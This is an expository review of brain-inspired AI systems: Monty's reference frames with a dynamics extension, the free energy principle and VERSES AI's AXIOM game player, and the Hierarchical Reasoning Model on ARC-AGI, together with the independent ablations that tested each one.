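Monty's reference frames also describe only objects at rest. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, treats them as the static case of a representation that includes motion. A recognised frame gives an object's position and orientation. Goria attaches the object's velocity, the forces on it and its mass distribution to the same frame, then uses the standard laws of rigid-body motion to predict how the object will move. When nothing moves, the extra terms drop out and Monty works as before.

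Goria first ran Monty in MuJoCo without the extension, in effect an outside check on the original results. Monty identified 95 percent of the 77 objects in known orientations, compared with the project's own figure of 98.3 percent, and about 87 percent with random orientations and noise.

The main experiment used four boxes with identical surfaces and a heavy ball hidden in a different place in each. Unmodified Monty scored 25 percent, the level of chance. The extended version identified 79 percent of the boxes after three simulated throws. A separate physics module scored 68 percent when it read Monty's list of hypotheses only once, and 84 percent when it read the list again after every throw. The gain therefore came from applying the evidence of motion repeatedly, and didn't require building the physics into the reference frame.

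Goria also presented the boxes without labels. The system correctly identified four kinds and, after revisiting the stored throws, sorted the boxes correctly. The same procedure failed on household shapes, finding nine kinds of mustard bottle where there were four. In both experiments, the simulator supplied the motion, and samples of the surface replaced Monty's camera.

Unlike the static theory, the extension predicts that neurons that track location on a spinning object should respond differently depending on where the patch of skin touching it lies, though nobody has recorded this yet. To follow the patch over the object, a column would have to subtract the motion of the surface beneath the skin, which is faster further from the axis. At the 8 radians per second typical of Goria's throws, a point 4 centimetres from the axis moves at about 0.3 metres per second.

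### From mugs to abstract thought

Clay and colleagues claim that seeing, hearing, language and conceptual thought all use the same algorithm, which relies on reference frames for mathematics and society as well as for physical objects such as mugs. They want Monty's successors to do anything the neocortex can do, including understanding language and other minds. They exclude tasks such as multiplying very large numbers, which they would leave to calculators.

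Some brain research points in this direction. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues scanned people who were imagining birds whose necks and legs changed length, and found a grid-like signal, as if the people were moving across a map with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other. Later studies found similar signals when people thought about social rank. But these quantities vary smoothly, so it is easy to define locations and movements for them. Defining these for a legal argument or a proof is much harder, and the theory has to do so before anyone can build a module that learns from one.

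So far, Monty has identified single rigid objects and judged their orientation. The theory's larger claim depends on the neocortex running one algorithm everywhere, which is the most disputed part of the theory. The specialised language and reasoning areas described earlier don't refute this, since identical columns could specialise by receiving different inputs. But language models have proved new theorems without learning from a moving sensor, so machines don't need one for abstract reasoning. The theory would have stronger support if a learning module, with its algorithm unchanged, learned something that doesn't involve physical space, such as family relationships or the grammar of a small language, from as few examples as Monty needs to learn a mug.

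## The free energy principle and the AXIOM game player

Monty keeps several hypotheses about an object and moves its sensor to where their predictions differ. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that the whole brain works in roughly this way. According to his free energy principle, perception, learning and action all reduce a single quantity, which measures how badly a creature's model of the world fits what it senses. The principle includes predictive coding, an older and narrower theory of the visual cortex. In 2025 the company VERSES AI, with Friston as its chief scientist, used these ideas to build AXIOM, a program that learns simple video games from very little play.

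### Predictive coding

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of why so many connections in the visual cortex run backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. In their model these connections carry predictions of the input to the earlier area, and the forward connections carry only the prediction error, the part of the input that the predictions missed. Each level adjusts its estimate until the errors above and below it are as small as possible. Predictive coding places these sensory errors throughout the cortex, and they are distinct from the reward errors of dopamine neurons.

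Suppose a level has to estimate the brightness of a patch. The level above predicts 3, and the input is 5. The estimate starts at 3, so it matches the prediction but is 2 below the input, and this error pushes it up. At 4 it differs from each by 1, the two errors balance, and it stops changing. If the input is three times as reliable as the prediction, the estimate settles at 4.5 instead. Friston calls this reliability "precision" and suggests that paying attention to something means raising the precision of its errors.

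Rao and Ballard trained their model on photographs of natural scenes, and its error units reproduced a puzzling property of many V1 cells, which respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond their patch of the image. Edges in natural scenes rarely stop at the border of a small patch, so the model's higher level predicts long bars well, leaving little error, but predicts short bars poorly. When Rao and Ballard switched off the backward connections, the error units responded to long bars too. Cells that seem to detect the ends of lines could therefore be signaling prediction errors.

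### Free energy in a two-state example

Friston's wider claim starts from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations. Call the hidden state $s$, the observation $o$ and the creature's current belief about the state $q(s)$. The variational free energy is

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The first term is the gap between the belief and the true posterior, which is the belief Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise of the observation. Language models reduce the same quantity when they learn to predict text, but here it is computed with natural logarithms.

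Calculating surprise directly means adding up every possible cause of an observation, which is hopeless in a rich model. Free energy avoids this because there is another way to write it that needs only the belief and the generative model:

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

Since the gap can't be negative, free energy is never lower than the surprise. Reducing free energy therefore brings the belief closer to the right answer without anyone having to know that answer. Statisticians use the same method, called variational inference, for problems unrelated to brains.

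Suppose someone hears scratching at the door. Beforehand, the cat was equally likely to be outside or not. The probability of scratching is 0.8 if the cat is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of scratching is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. For a belief that gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, the second formula gives a free energy of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916.

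| Belief that the cat is there | Gap from the true posterior | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (the true posterior) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.181 | 0.693 | 0.874 |

Perception changes the belief, which can lower free energy no further than 0.693. Learning changes the model. If the cat turns out to be there on most evenings and the prior probability rises to 0.9, scratching has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.301. Action changes the observation. Once the listener has let the cat in, silence has a probability of 0.8 under the model and a surprise of 0.223. Friston calls acting to make observations fit the model "active inference".

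### Choosing actions

To plan, an agent has to evaluate observations that it hasn't made yet. For this, active inference uses the expected free energy of a policy $\pi$, which is a sequence of actions:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid \pi)\big]\Big]$$

The first term stands in for reward. The theory expresses goals as observations the agent expects to make, so $\tilde p(o)$ is high for outcomes the agent prefers. The second term is information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. The best policy has the lowest $G$, so it brings preferred outcomes, useful information, or both.

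In the example, someone who has not yet listened at the door is completely uncertain, with an entropy of 0.693. Listening reduces this to 0.500 on average, a gain of 0.193, so the agent should listen first even if doing so worsens the first term by up to 0.193. Someone who is already 99 percent sure that the cat is there would gain only about 0.008 and should open the door. The agent therefore explores less as it learns, without needing a separate rule.

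*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) contrasts information gain with the exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning theory, which usually come from uncertainty about value. Information gain covers anything in the agent's model, whether or not it affects reward, so the agent might spend time, or even accept punishment, to learn things that do not help it.

### Three objections

Critics often complain that the free energy principle is true by construction. Friston argues that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings will look as if it were reducing free energy, so no behaviour could count against the principle. He largely accepts the criticism and compares the principle to that of stationary action in physics, which nobody tests directly either. Scientists can instead test process theories, such as predictive coding, which specify how a particular brain reduces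 free energy. This division is reasonable, but it means that a successful test of predictive coding gives little support to the principle, because a failed test wouldn't have counted against it.

The principle may not hold as widely as this defence assumes. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied a class of simple linear systems and found that the conditions in Friston's derivation held for only a narrow range of them. So the mathematics may be sound and still not apply to most living things.

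A second complaint is the dark room puzzle. If animals avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the animal's model. An animal that expects to eat and to see changing surroundings would find an endless dark room very surprising. This solves the puzzle, but the explanation now depends on what the animal expects. Without independent evidence of those expectations, a theorist can account for almost any behaviour by saying that the animal expected to behave that way.

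Information gain is another answer to the dark room problem, since an agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn. However, it does not always work in practice. Champion, Bonheme and Bowman built a deep active inference agent step by step and compared a version that minimised expected free energy with one that only maximised reward. Only the reward version solved their task. The other chose the same action almost every time and became very good at predicting its results, much like an agent that stays in the dark room. The fault lay in how deep networks usually approximate information gain, so the result counts against that approximation more than against the formula.

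The last objection concerns where the formula for expected free energy comes from. In 2021 Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley concluded that it is not simply variational free energy extended into the future. The extension they considered most natural discourages exploration, because it penalises observations that would change the agent's beliefs. In 2025 Bert de Vries and colleagues answered that planning by expected free energy does follow from minimising a variational free energy, provided that the model includes extra priors that favour informative outcomes. This gives the formula a stronger justification, but someone still has to add the preference for information, so curiosity is an assumption of active inference and not a consequence of minimising free energy. Two of the critics, Tschantz and Buckley, later helped build AXIOM.

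### Tests of predictive coding in the cortex

Some experiments have found the error signals that predictive coding requires. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run on a ball through a virtual corridor and occasionally froze the scene while the mouse kept running. Many neurons in V1 responded strongly to the freeze, as if comparing what the mouse saw with what its running should have produced. In monkeys, Travis Meyer and Carl Olson showed pairs of pictures in a fixed order for weeks. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex then responded much more strongly when the wrong picture came second.

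Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem challenged the mouse result in 2021. They showed mice a pattern of moving stripes that stopped unexpectedly, and the stripes' motion was not linked to the animals' running. V1 neurons still responded strongly to the stops, and more strongly when the mice were running. Muzzu and Saleem concluded that ordinary visual and movement signals could produce such responses without a comparison with a prediction.

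Another problem is that neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus, so a strong response to a new one may only mean that they haven't adapted to it. Jacob Westerberg and colleagues (2024) separated this effect from surprise by repeating a sequence of three identical images followed by a different one until the change was expected. Occasionally they showed the same image a fourth time, which was unexpected but not new. Under predictive coding, this should cause an error signal. In recordings from mice and monkeys, the signal was weak, absent in most visual areas, and clearer in the prefrontal cortex. In an earlier study of V1 and V4 in monkeys, Selina Solomon and colleagues found nearly identical responses to expected and unexpected images in a learned sequence.

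These results count against the idea that every area of the cortex signals errors about every kind of prediction. They fit better with a narrower theory, in which higher areas detect violations of learned sequences and early areas respond mainly to the stimulus. The disputed mouse experiments leave open whether early areas also predict the effects of an animal's own movements. The results weaken Rao and Ballard's model less than the general theory, because the model concerned spatial context within an image, which none of these experiments tested.

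*Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from living neurons in support of the free energy principle. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and others grew rat neurons on a plate of electrodes and stimulated them with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources. Over many sessions, groups of neurons came to respond to one source or the other, and a free energy model fitted to the early sessions predicted the later changes. But the neurons could not affect the signals, so the experiment tested perception and learning without action. Other learning rules might also have predicted the same result.

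### How AXIOM works

In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) set out to show that active inference could handle many tasks without being tailored by hand to each one. The team came from VERSES AI, the University of Sussex, the Technical University of Dresden and University College London. AXIOM has no neural network. It consists of four mixture models, statistical models that sort data into groups, each with its own typical values and spread. The table includes the brain regions that VERSES AI assigned to these models in *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*.

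| Mixture model | What it sorts | Region named by VERSES AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels into objects, by colour and position | Occipital lobe |
| Identity | Objects into types, by colour and shape | Temporal lobe |
| Transition | Movements into a shared stock of simple motions, such as falling | Frontal lobe |
| Recurrent | Situations into kinds, each with a likely next motion and reward | Frontal and parietal lobes |

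In a game called Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs. The slot model finds the coloured shapes on the screen, and the identity model learns three types of object: bucket, bomber and bomb. The transition model learns a few motions, each a linear formula that gives an object's next state from its current one. The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next and whether a reward follows, based on the object's position, speed and type, its nearest neighbour and the player's action. It can learn, for instance, that a bomb beside the bucket brings a point.

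AXIOM begins with few groups and adds more as it plays. For each new observation, it finds the existing group that gives the observation the highest probability density, then compares that density with the one an empty group would give, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$. For example, if the best group gives a density of 0.001, the empty group gives 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, AXIOM creates a new group because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is larger than 0.001. A smaller $\alpha$ makes new groups less likely. A single event can therefore start a group, much as one exposure adds points to Monty's model of an object, and AXIOM needs no replay.

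On its own, this process would create a separate group for every place where a ball had been lost. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore tries merging pairs of groups in the recurrent model. It keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data that the model itself generates. After enough mergers, AXIOM has learned that losing the ball anywhere along the bottom edge reduces the score by one point.

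To choose an action, AXIOM generates 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and simulates each one three times with its model. It scores every sequence by predicted reward plus information gain, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again at the next step. The two terms have equal weight in the formula for expected free energy, but the developers chose to multiply the information gain by 0.1, so the balance between them does not come from the theory.

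### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The team also wrote the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that resemble Pong, Breakout, Freeway and other classics. They compared AXIOM with two neural-network agents known for learning from little data. BBF, a distant descendant of the DQN, learns the value of actions directly. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and each score is the average of ten runs. The two right-hand columns show AXIOM with one part switched off, and the last row is the sum of the ten scores.

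| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
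| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |
| Total | 712 | 15 | 21 | 849 | 371 |

AXIOM's lead over DreamerV3 and BBF is very large in Gold and Hunt and large in Explode and Fruits. According to the paper, AXIOM scored higher than both or on a par with them in every game, which is generous, since both did better on Cross and Drive. VERSES AI told a general audience that AXIOM beat both on all ten games. The company's headline figure was a normalised score of 0.77 for AXIOM, against 0.48 for DreamerV3 and 0.49 for BBF, where 0 is random play and 0.5 is competent.

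BBF and DreamerV3 improved with more training. After 100,000 steps, BBF played Hunt about as well as AXIOM had after 10,000, but DreamerV3 still played it almost at random. In Gold, both levelled off below AXIOM's earlier score. They also received downscaled images, while AXIOM received full-resolution ones, which may have helped it with small objects.

AXIOM used 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, against 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning took AXIOM another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step, and BBF doesn't plan. The paper reports that AXIOM and BBF both finish a run in about half an hour and DreamerV3 in two and a half hours. The paper's per-step figures imply 45 to 92 minutes for AXIOM, so BBF was probably the fastest of the three.

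The developers also changed the games halfway through. Replacing squares with circles and triangles barely affected AXIOM. When all the colours changed, it often mistook familiar objects for new ones, and its score dropped before recovering. Because the developers could read the model, they could set it to ignore colour, which prevented the drop in games where shape alone identifies an object. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, possibly because it had not yet learned much that a change could disrupt.

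### Later checks

The only replication so far comes from a consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics. *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) reports ten runs of AXIOM and DreamerV3 on each game, with scores close to the original ones. DreamerV3 scored higher on Cross, Drive and Impact, and AXIOM scored higher on the other seven. AXIOM took 475 milliseconds per step on average, a little under half DreamerV3's time. The title page calls the report an independent validation, but lists one of the three people who prepared it as a VERSES research assistant. The replication didn't include BBF or repeat the tests with parts of AXIOM switched off. It is good evidence that the published scores are reproducible, but it doesn't explain why AXIOM does well.

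Da Costa and colleagues, some of whom also worked at VERSES, reviewed the result later in 2025 and called AXIOM's performance "competitive" with neural networks. They also said methods for growing a model's structure are still limited in scale and need testing in more complicated environments.

VERSES AI had a commercial interest in the results. It planned to include AXIOM in Genius, its product for businesses, and invited customers to sign up. In June 2026 VERSES AI (2026), still describing itself as a cognitive computing company, announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations. The decision may have had nothing to do with the science, but someone else will probably have to run any larger test of AXIOM.

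### Free energy or objects?

The column without information gain is the closest test of active inference. That version of AXIOM plans for reward alone, which makes it an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual model of the game. It scored higher than the full system in eight of the ten games, though only the differences in Cross and Drive exceed the normal variation between runs. Information gain, the term that distinguishes expected free energy from reward, therefore contributed nothing to AXIOM's lead over the neural networks, and on balance it lowered the score.

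Information gain lowered AXIOM's score in Cross, a game in which the player has to cross a road and loses a point for each collision. Collisions are informative at first, so the full AXIOM kept walking into cars to learn about them. Without information gain, it gave up after a few collisions and stayed at the side of the road, which gave it the best score of any system. This was, in effect, the dark room strategy, and it worked well in a game this short. Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find. That is plausible, since an agent that never crosses the road can't discover rewards on the other side, but they haven't tested it yet.

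AXIOM also uses free energy to learn, since every update to its four models reduces variational free energy. But this is the method statisticians use, and it would work equally well if Friston were wrong about brains. Merging is more plausibly a contribution from Friston's research, since he and his colleagues developed the technique. Without merging, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, the two games in which the player moves freely in two dimensions and has to apply what it learned in one place to another. Its total score without merging was still far higher than either neural network's.

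That leaves the built-in knowledge about objects. AXIOM is built on the assumptions that the world consists of objects with a constant colour and shape, that they move smoothly, and that they affect each other only when they are close. The team designed the games to fit these assumptions, with single-coloured shapes and consistent physics. VERSES AI explained that Atari games have quirks that conflict with such assumptions, and described Gameworld 10k as a test of the idea that an agent with the right built-in knowledge can learn as quickly as people do. Adding more knowledge improved the results further, with the total rising from 712 to 935 when the developers set the distance at which objects interact by hand instead of letting AXIOM learn it.

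Most of AXIOM's lead therefore probably comes from its assumptions about objects, together with a learning method that can build on single events. Nobody has measured the share exactly, because no ablation removed the objects. Researchers could measure it by giving DreamerV3 the same list of objects that AXIOM's slot model extracts, or by running AXIOM on the original Atari games, where some of its assumptions are false. Heins and colleagues hope to reach Atari eventually, but they say that AXIOM would first have to learn from data the basic assumptions that its developers now supply.

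## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and what made it work

Researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and Tsinghua University published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025 and modelled it on slow and fast regions of the brain. It has only 27 million parameters but beat much larger language models on a well-known set of puzzles. Other teams have since run ablations, removing or changing parts of the model to find out why it did so well. Outside teams have not yet done this for AXIOM.

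### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, there are ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts.

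Chollet defines general intelligence as a system's ability to learn new skills efficiently and to solve problems its designers neither built nor trained it for. A test of this ability has to make preparation useless, so every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, and the organisation ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for official scores private. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has more complex rules, but each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public. For years the puzzles were easy for people and hard for machines, so many researchers treated them as a test of general intelligence.

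### Two modules at two speeds

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took three ideas from neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do. Higher and lower areas also run at different speeds, which the researchers link to slow and fast brain waves. Feedback connections let the brain refine a first answer repeatedly. These ideas concern the brain's algorithm, the middle one of Marr's levels, and the researchers say that HRM's modules do not correspond to particular brain waves. In a July 2025 press release on ACN Newswire, Sapient's founder, Guan Wang, went further and said that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

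HRM has a high-level and a low-level module. Both are small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with four layers each. Each module has a state, which is a large array of numbers. The low-level module updates its state $z_L$ several times, using the puzzle $x$ and the high-level state $z_H$. The high-level module then updates once:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

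In the published experiments, each pass updates the low-level module twice and the high-level module once, then repeats that sequence. Each of the six updates runs four layers, so a pass has 24 layers of computation. HRM starts the next pass from the states it has reached, and after 16 passes it has run 384 layers using only eight distinct ones. Wang and colleagues argue that hard puzzles need this depth, which ordinary transformers lack. A network that repeats one update tends to settle, after which further steps change little. HRM's two speeds are meant to prevent this, because each change in the high-level state gives the low-level module a new problem.

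Training a loop exactly means storing every intermediate state and working backwards through all of them. This takes a lot of memory, and Wang and colleagues doubt that brains do it. They therefore work back through only the last update of each module and treat everything earlier as constant. They justify this one-step gradient by assuming that the loop reaches a fixed point, a state $z^*$ that the update $F$ leaves unchanged. The gradient with respect to a weight $\theta$ is then

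$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (1 + J + J^2 + \dots)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the new state depends on the old one. HRM keeps only the 1. Suppose the state is a single number and the update is $0.5z + \theta$. The fixed point is $2\theta$, so the true gradient is 2, and the one-step version gives 1. It has the right sign but half the size. If the loop stops before it settles, the justification no longer holds.

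After every pass, HRM produces an answer, and training adjusts the weights before the next pass. HRM also learns when to stop, using a small extra output that estimates the values of stopping and continuing. Stopping earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right, and the value of continuing is the higher of the two values estimated after the next pass. If stopping is worth 0.6 and continuing 0.8, HRM makes another pass. This method, Q-learning, is closely related to temporal-difference learning. Wang and colleagues compare this stopping rule to the way people switch between quick and deliberate thinking.

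### The claimed results

Wang and colleagues trained HRM from scratch on about 1,000 examples for each kind of puzzle. It scored 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5 percent. It also solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest route through 74.5 percent of large mazes. The language models tested for comparison solved none of the Sudokus or the mazes.

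The figure of 1,000 training examples does not count altered copies. Training used 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku and 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each ARC puzzle. Wang and colleagues also advertise nearly perfect Sudoku results, but those came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

They then looked for a resemblance to real brains. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher areas varies along more independent dimensions than activity in lower areas. A standard measure of this is the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along dimension $i$:

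$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Variance spread evenly over four dimensions gives a participation ratio of 4, and variance in a single dimension gives 1. Before training, HRM's high-level and low-level states both had a ratio of about 41. After training on Sudoku, the high-level state had a ratio of 90 and the low-level state 30. The high-level ratio was therefore about three times the low-level one, compared with 2.25 times in mice. Wang and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational.

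### What ARC Prize found

In August 2025, ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which the organisation called impressive for such a small model, and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which it did not consider meaningful progress. The ARC-AGI-1 score was lower than HRM's score on the public puzzles, but a model that had merely overfitted those puzzles might have scored 10 percent or less.

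Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, then led a series of ablations. The most important one replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, this version came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and it matched HRM when training used only one pass. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

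The repeated passes mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled accuracy. Most of the benefit came from using them in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The learned halting rule changed accuracy by only a few points compared with always making 16 passes.

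These results also explain a comparison in the original paper. Wang and colleagues replaced HRM with a transformer of the same size, which scored 21 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so HRM seemed to double the score. But by their description, HRM differed from this baseline in both its hierarchy and its halting rule, which comes with repeated passes. Most of the improvement probably came from the repeated passes.

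ARC Prize also found that HRM learns ARC puzzles in an unusual way. Training presents each of a puzzle's example pairs separately, with a code that identifies the puzzle and any alteration made to it. The network has to learn which rule belongs to which code, because at test time it receives only the new grid and the code. It therefore has to train on the examples from every puzzle it will be tested on. The test answers stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, but HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

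When Schürholt's team removed the 560 other puzzles from the training data and kept only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, accuracy fell from 41 to 31 percent. Most of the score therefore came from fitting the network to the puzzles in the test. ARC Prize compares this to CompressARC, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's system that trains a new network on each puzzle. According to Chollet and colleagues, CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and solves 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1. The comparison with o3-mini is less direct than it looks, because a language model reads a puzzle's examples and then answers without changing its weights.

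### Simpler models with higher scores

Tomaso Poggio, who had worked with Marr on stereo vision, was part of an MIT team that tested HRM on Sudoku. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers. This version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also found that the released code almost always skips the halting rule at test time and makes every pass. Turning the rule on did not improve accuracy. They argue that the one-step gradient amounts to the way engineers already train diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, so it isn't a special link between HRM and the brain.

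Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal built a simpler system than HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes it as a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters on Sudoku and ARC. TRM also keeps two states, but she explains them without biology, as the current answer and working notes. The network updates the notes six times, then the answer once. TRM scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, 85.3 percent on the mazes and 87.4 percent on the Sudokus, all higher than HRM's scores.

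Her ablations on Sudoku show what the parts of the design contribute.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Using two states helps, but using two networks lowers the score. The one-step gradient lowers it more than any other change in the table, though Wang and colleagues had defended that gradient partly on biological grounds. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's loop has not settled when training applies the one-step gradient, because it has made only four updates by then. TRM instead backpropagates through all seven updates of its last cycle.

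Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, traced the gains to looping itself. They started from the Universal Transformer, a design published years before HRM that repeats the same transformer layers. With the same amount of computation, an ordinary transformer solved 23.8 percent of ARC-AGI-1 on its first attempt, while a looped one solved 40 percent. When training followed only the last of the loop's eight steps, the score was 22.5 percent. Following all eight gave 36.3 percent, and following the last six gave 39.1 percent. Training through only part of the loop was therefore reasonable, but HRM probably followed too few steps. Their finished model scored 53.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while HRM scored 34.4 and 5.4 percent in their own tests.

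Doubts remain about what these simpler models' scores measure. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a TRM that solved 40 percent of the puzzles solved none when the puzzle codes were replaced with blank or random ones. Without a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, its score dropped to 29.25 percent. It reached 38.25 percent after its first reasoning cycle, so the later cycles added little at test time. This fits ARC Prize's finding that repetition helps mainly during training.

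### What the two modules do

A module can have a definite role even if the system would perform as well without it. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Rodrigues and Kang looked for such roles by interfering with HRM's states while it ran.

On Sudoku, the high-level state holds the developing solution. Freezing it early on lowered the share of correct cells by about 9 points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. On mazes, the low-level state seems to carry the route. When Rodrigues and Kang swapped in the low-level state from a different maze, the share of valid routes fell by 43 to 56 points from the fifth pass on, while swapping the high-level state did little until the last pass. But erasing the high-level state throughout harmed the routes more than erasing the low-level one, so both modules matter on mazes.

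The modules therefore do different things, but they don't have the fixed roles of slow planner and fast worker that the brain analogy suggests. The split also brought no clear gain in accuracy. A transformer with a single state, applied 16 times, solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. Rodrigues and Kang suggest the split is mainly useful to researchers, who can interfere with each state separately.

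Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a Sudoku with a single empty cell. Its answers stay wrong for several steps and then suddenly become right, or they settle on a wrong solution. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM seems to guess rather than reason, and they raised its accuracy by letting it make more and better guesses. The failure on nearly finished puzzles is hard to reconcile with a planner that directs a careful search. It would be less surprising in a network that had learned to improve poor answers but not to preserve good ones.

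### Replies and successors

In their public replies, the designers have mostly addressed points other than the ablations. They told ARC Prize that showing the model the examples directly worked well on larger sets of similar puzzles, but that the puzzle codes did much better on ARC's small set. ARC Prize didn't repeat this comparison. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Wang and the co-founder William Chen believed HRM could surpass transformers entirely, although both of its modules are transformers.

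Other teams built most directly on these findings, and their models dropped the hierarchy. Several of the researchers behind the Universal Reasoning Model later applied looping to language models. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Loopie, whose larger version has 20 billion parameters and runs every layer twice before moving to the next. It outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-parameter transformer that took about as long to train. Loopie did about 40 percent more arithmetic in that time because it used the hardware more efficiently.

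### ARC scores in late 2026

HRM's scores are now far behind. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the results of 4 December 2026, and the best reached 91.25 percent. These are specialised systems built for the contest.

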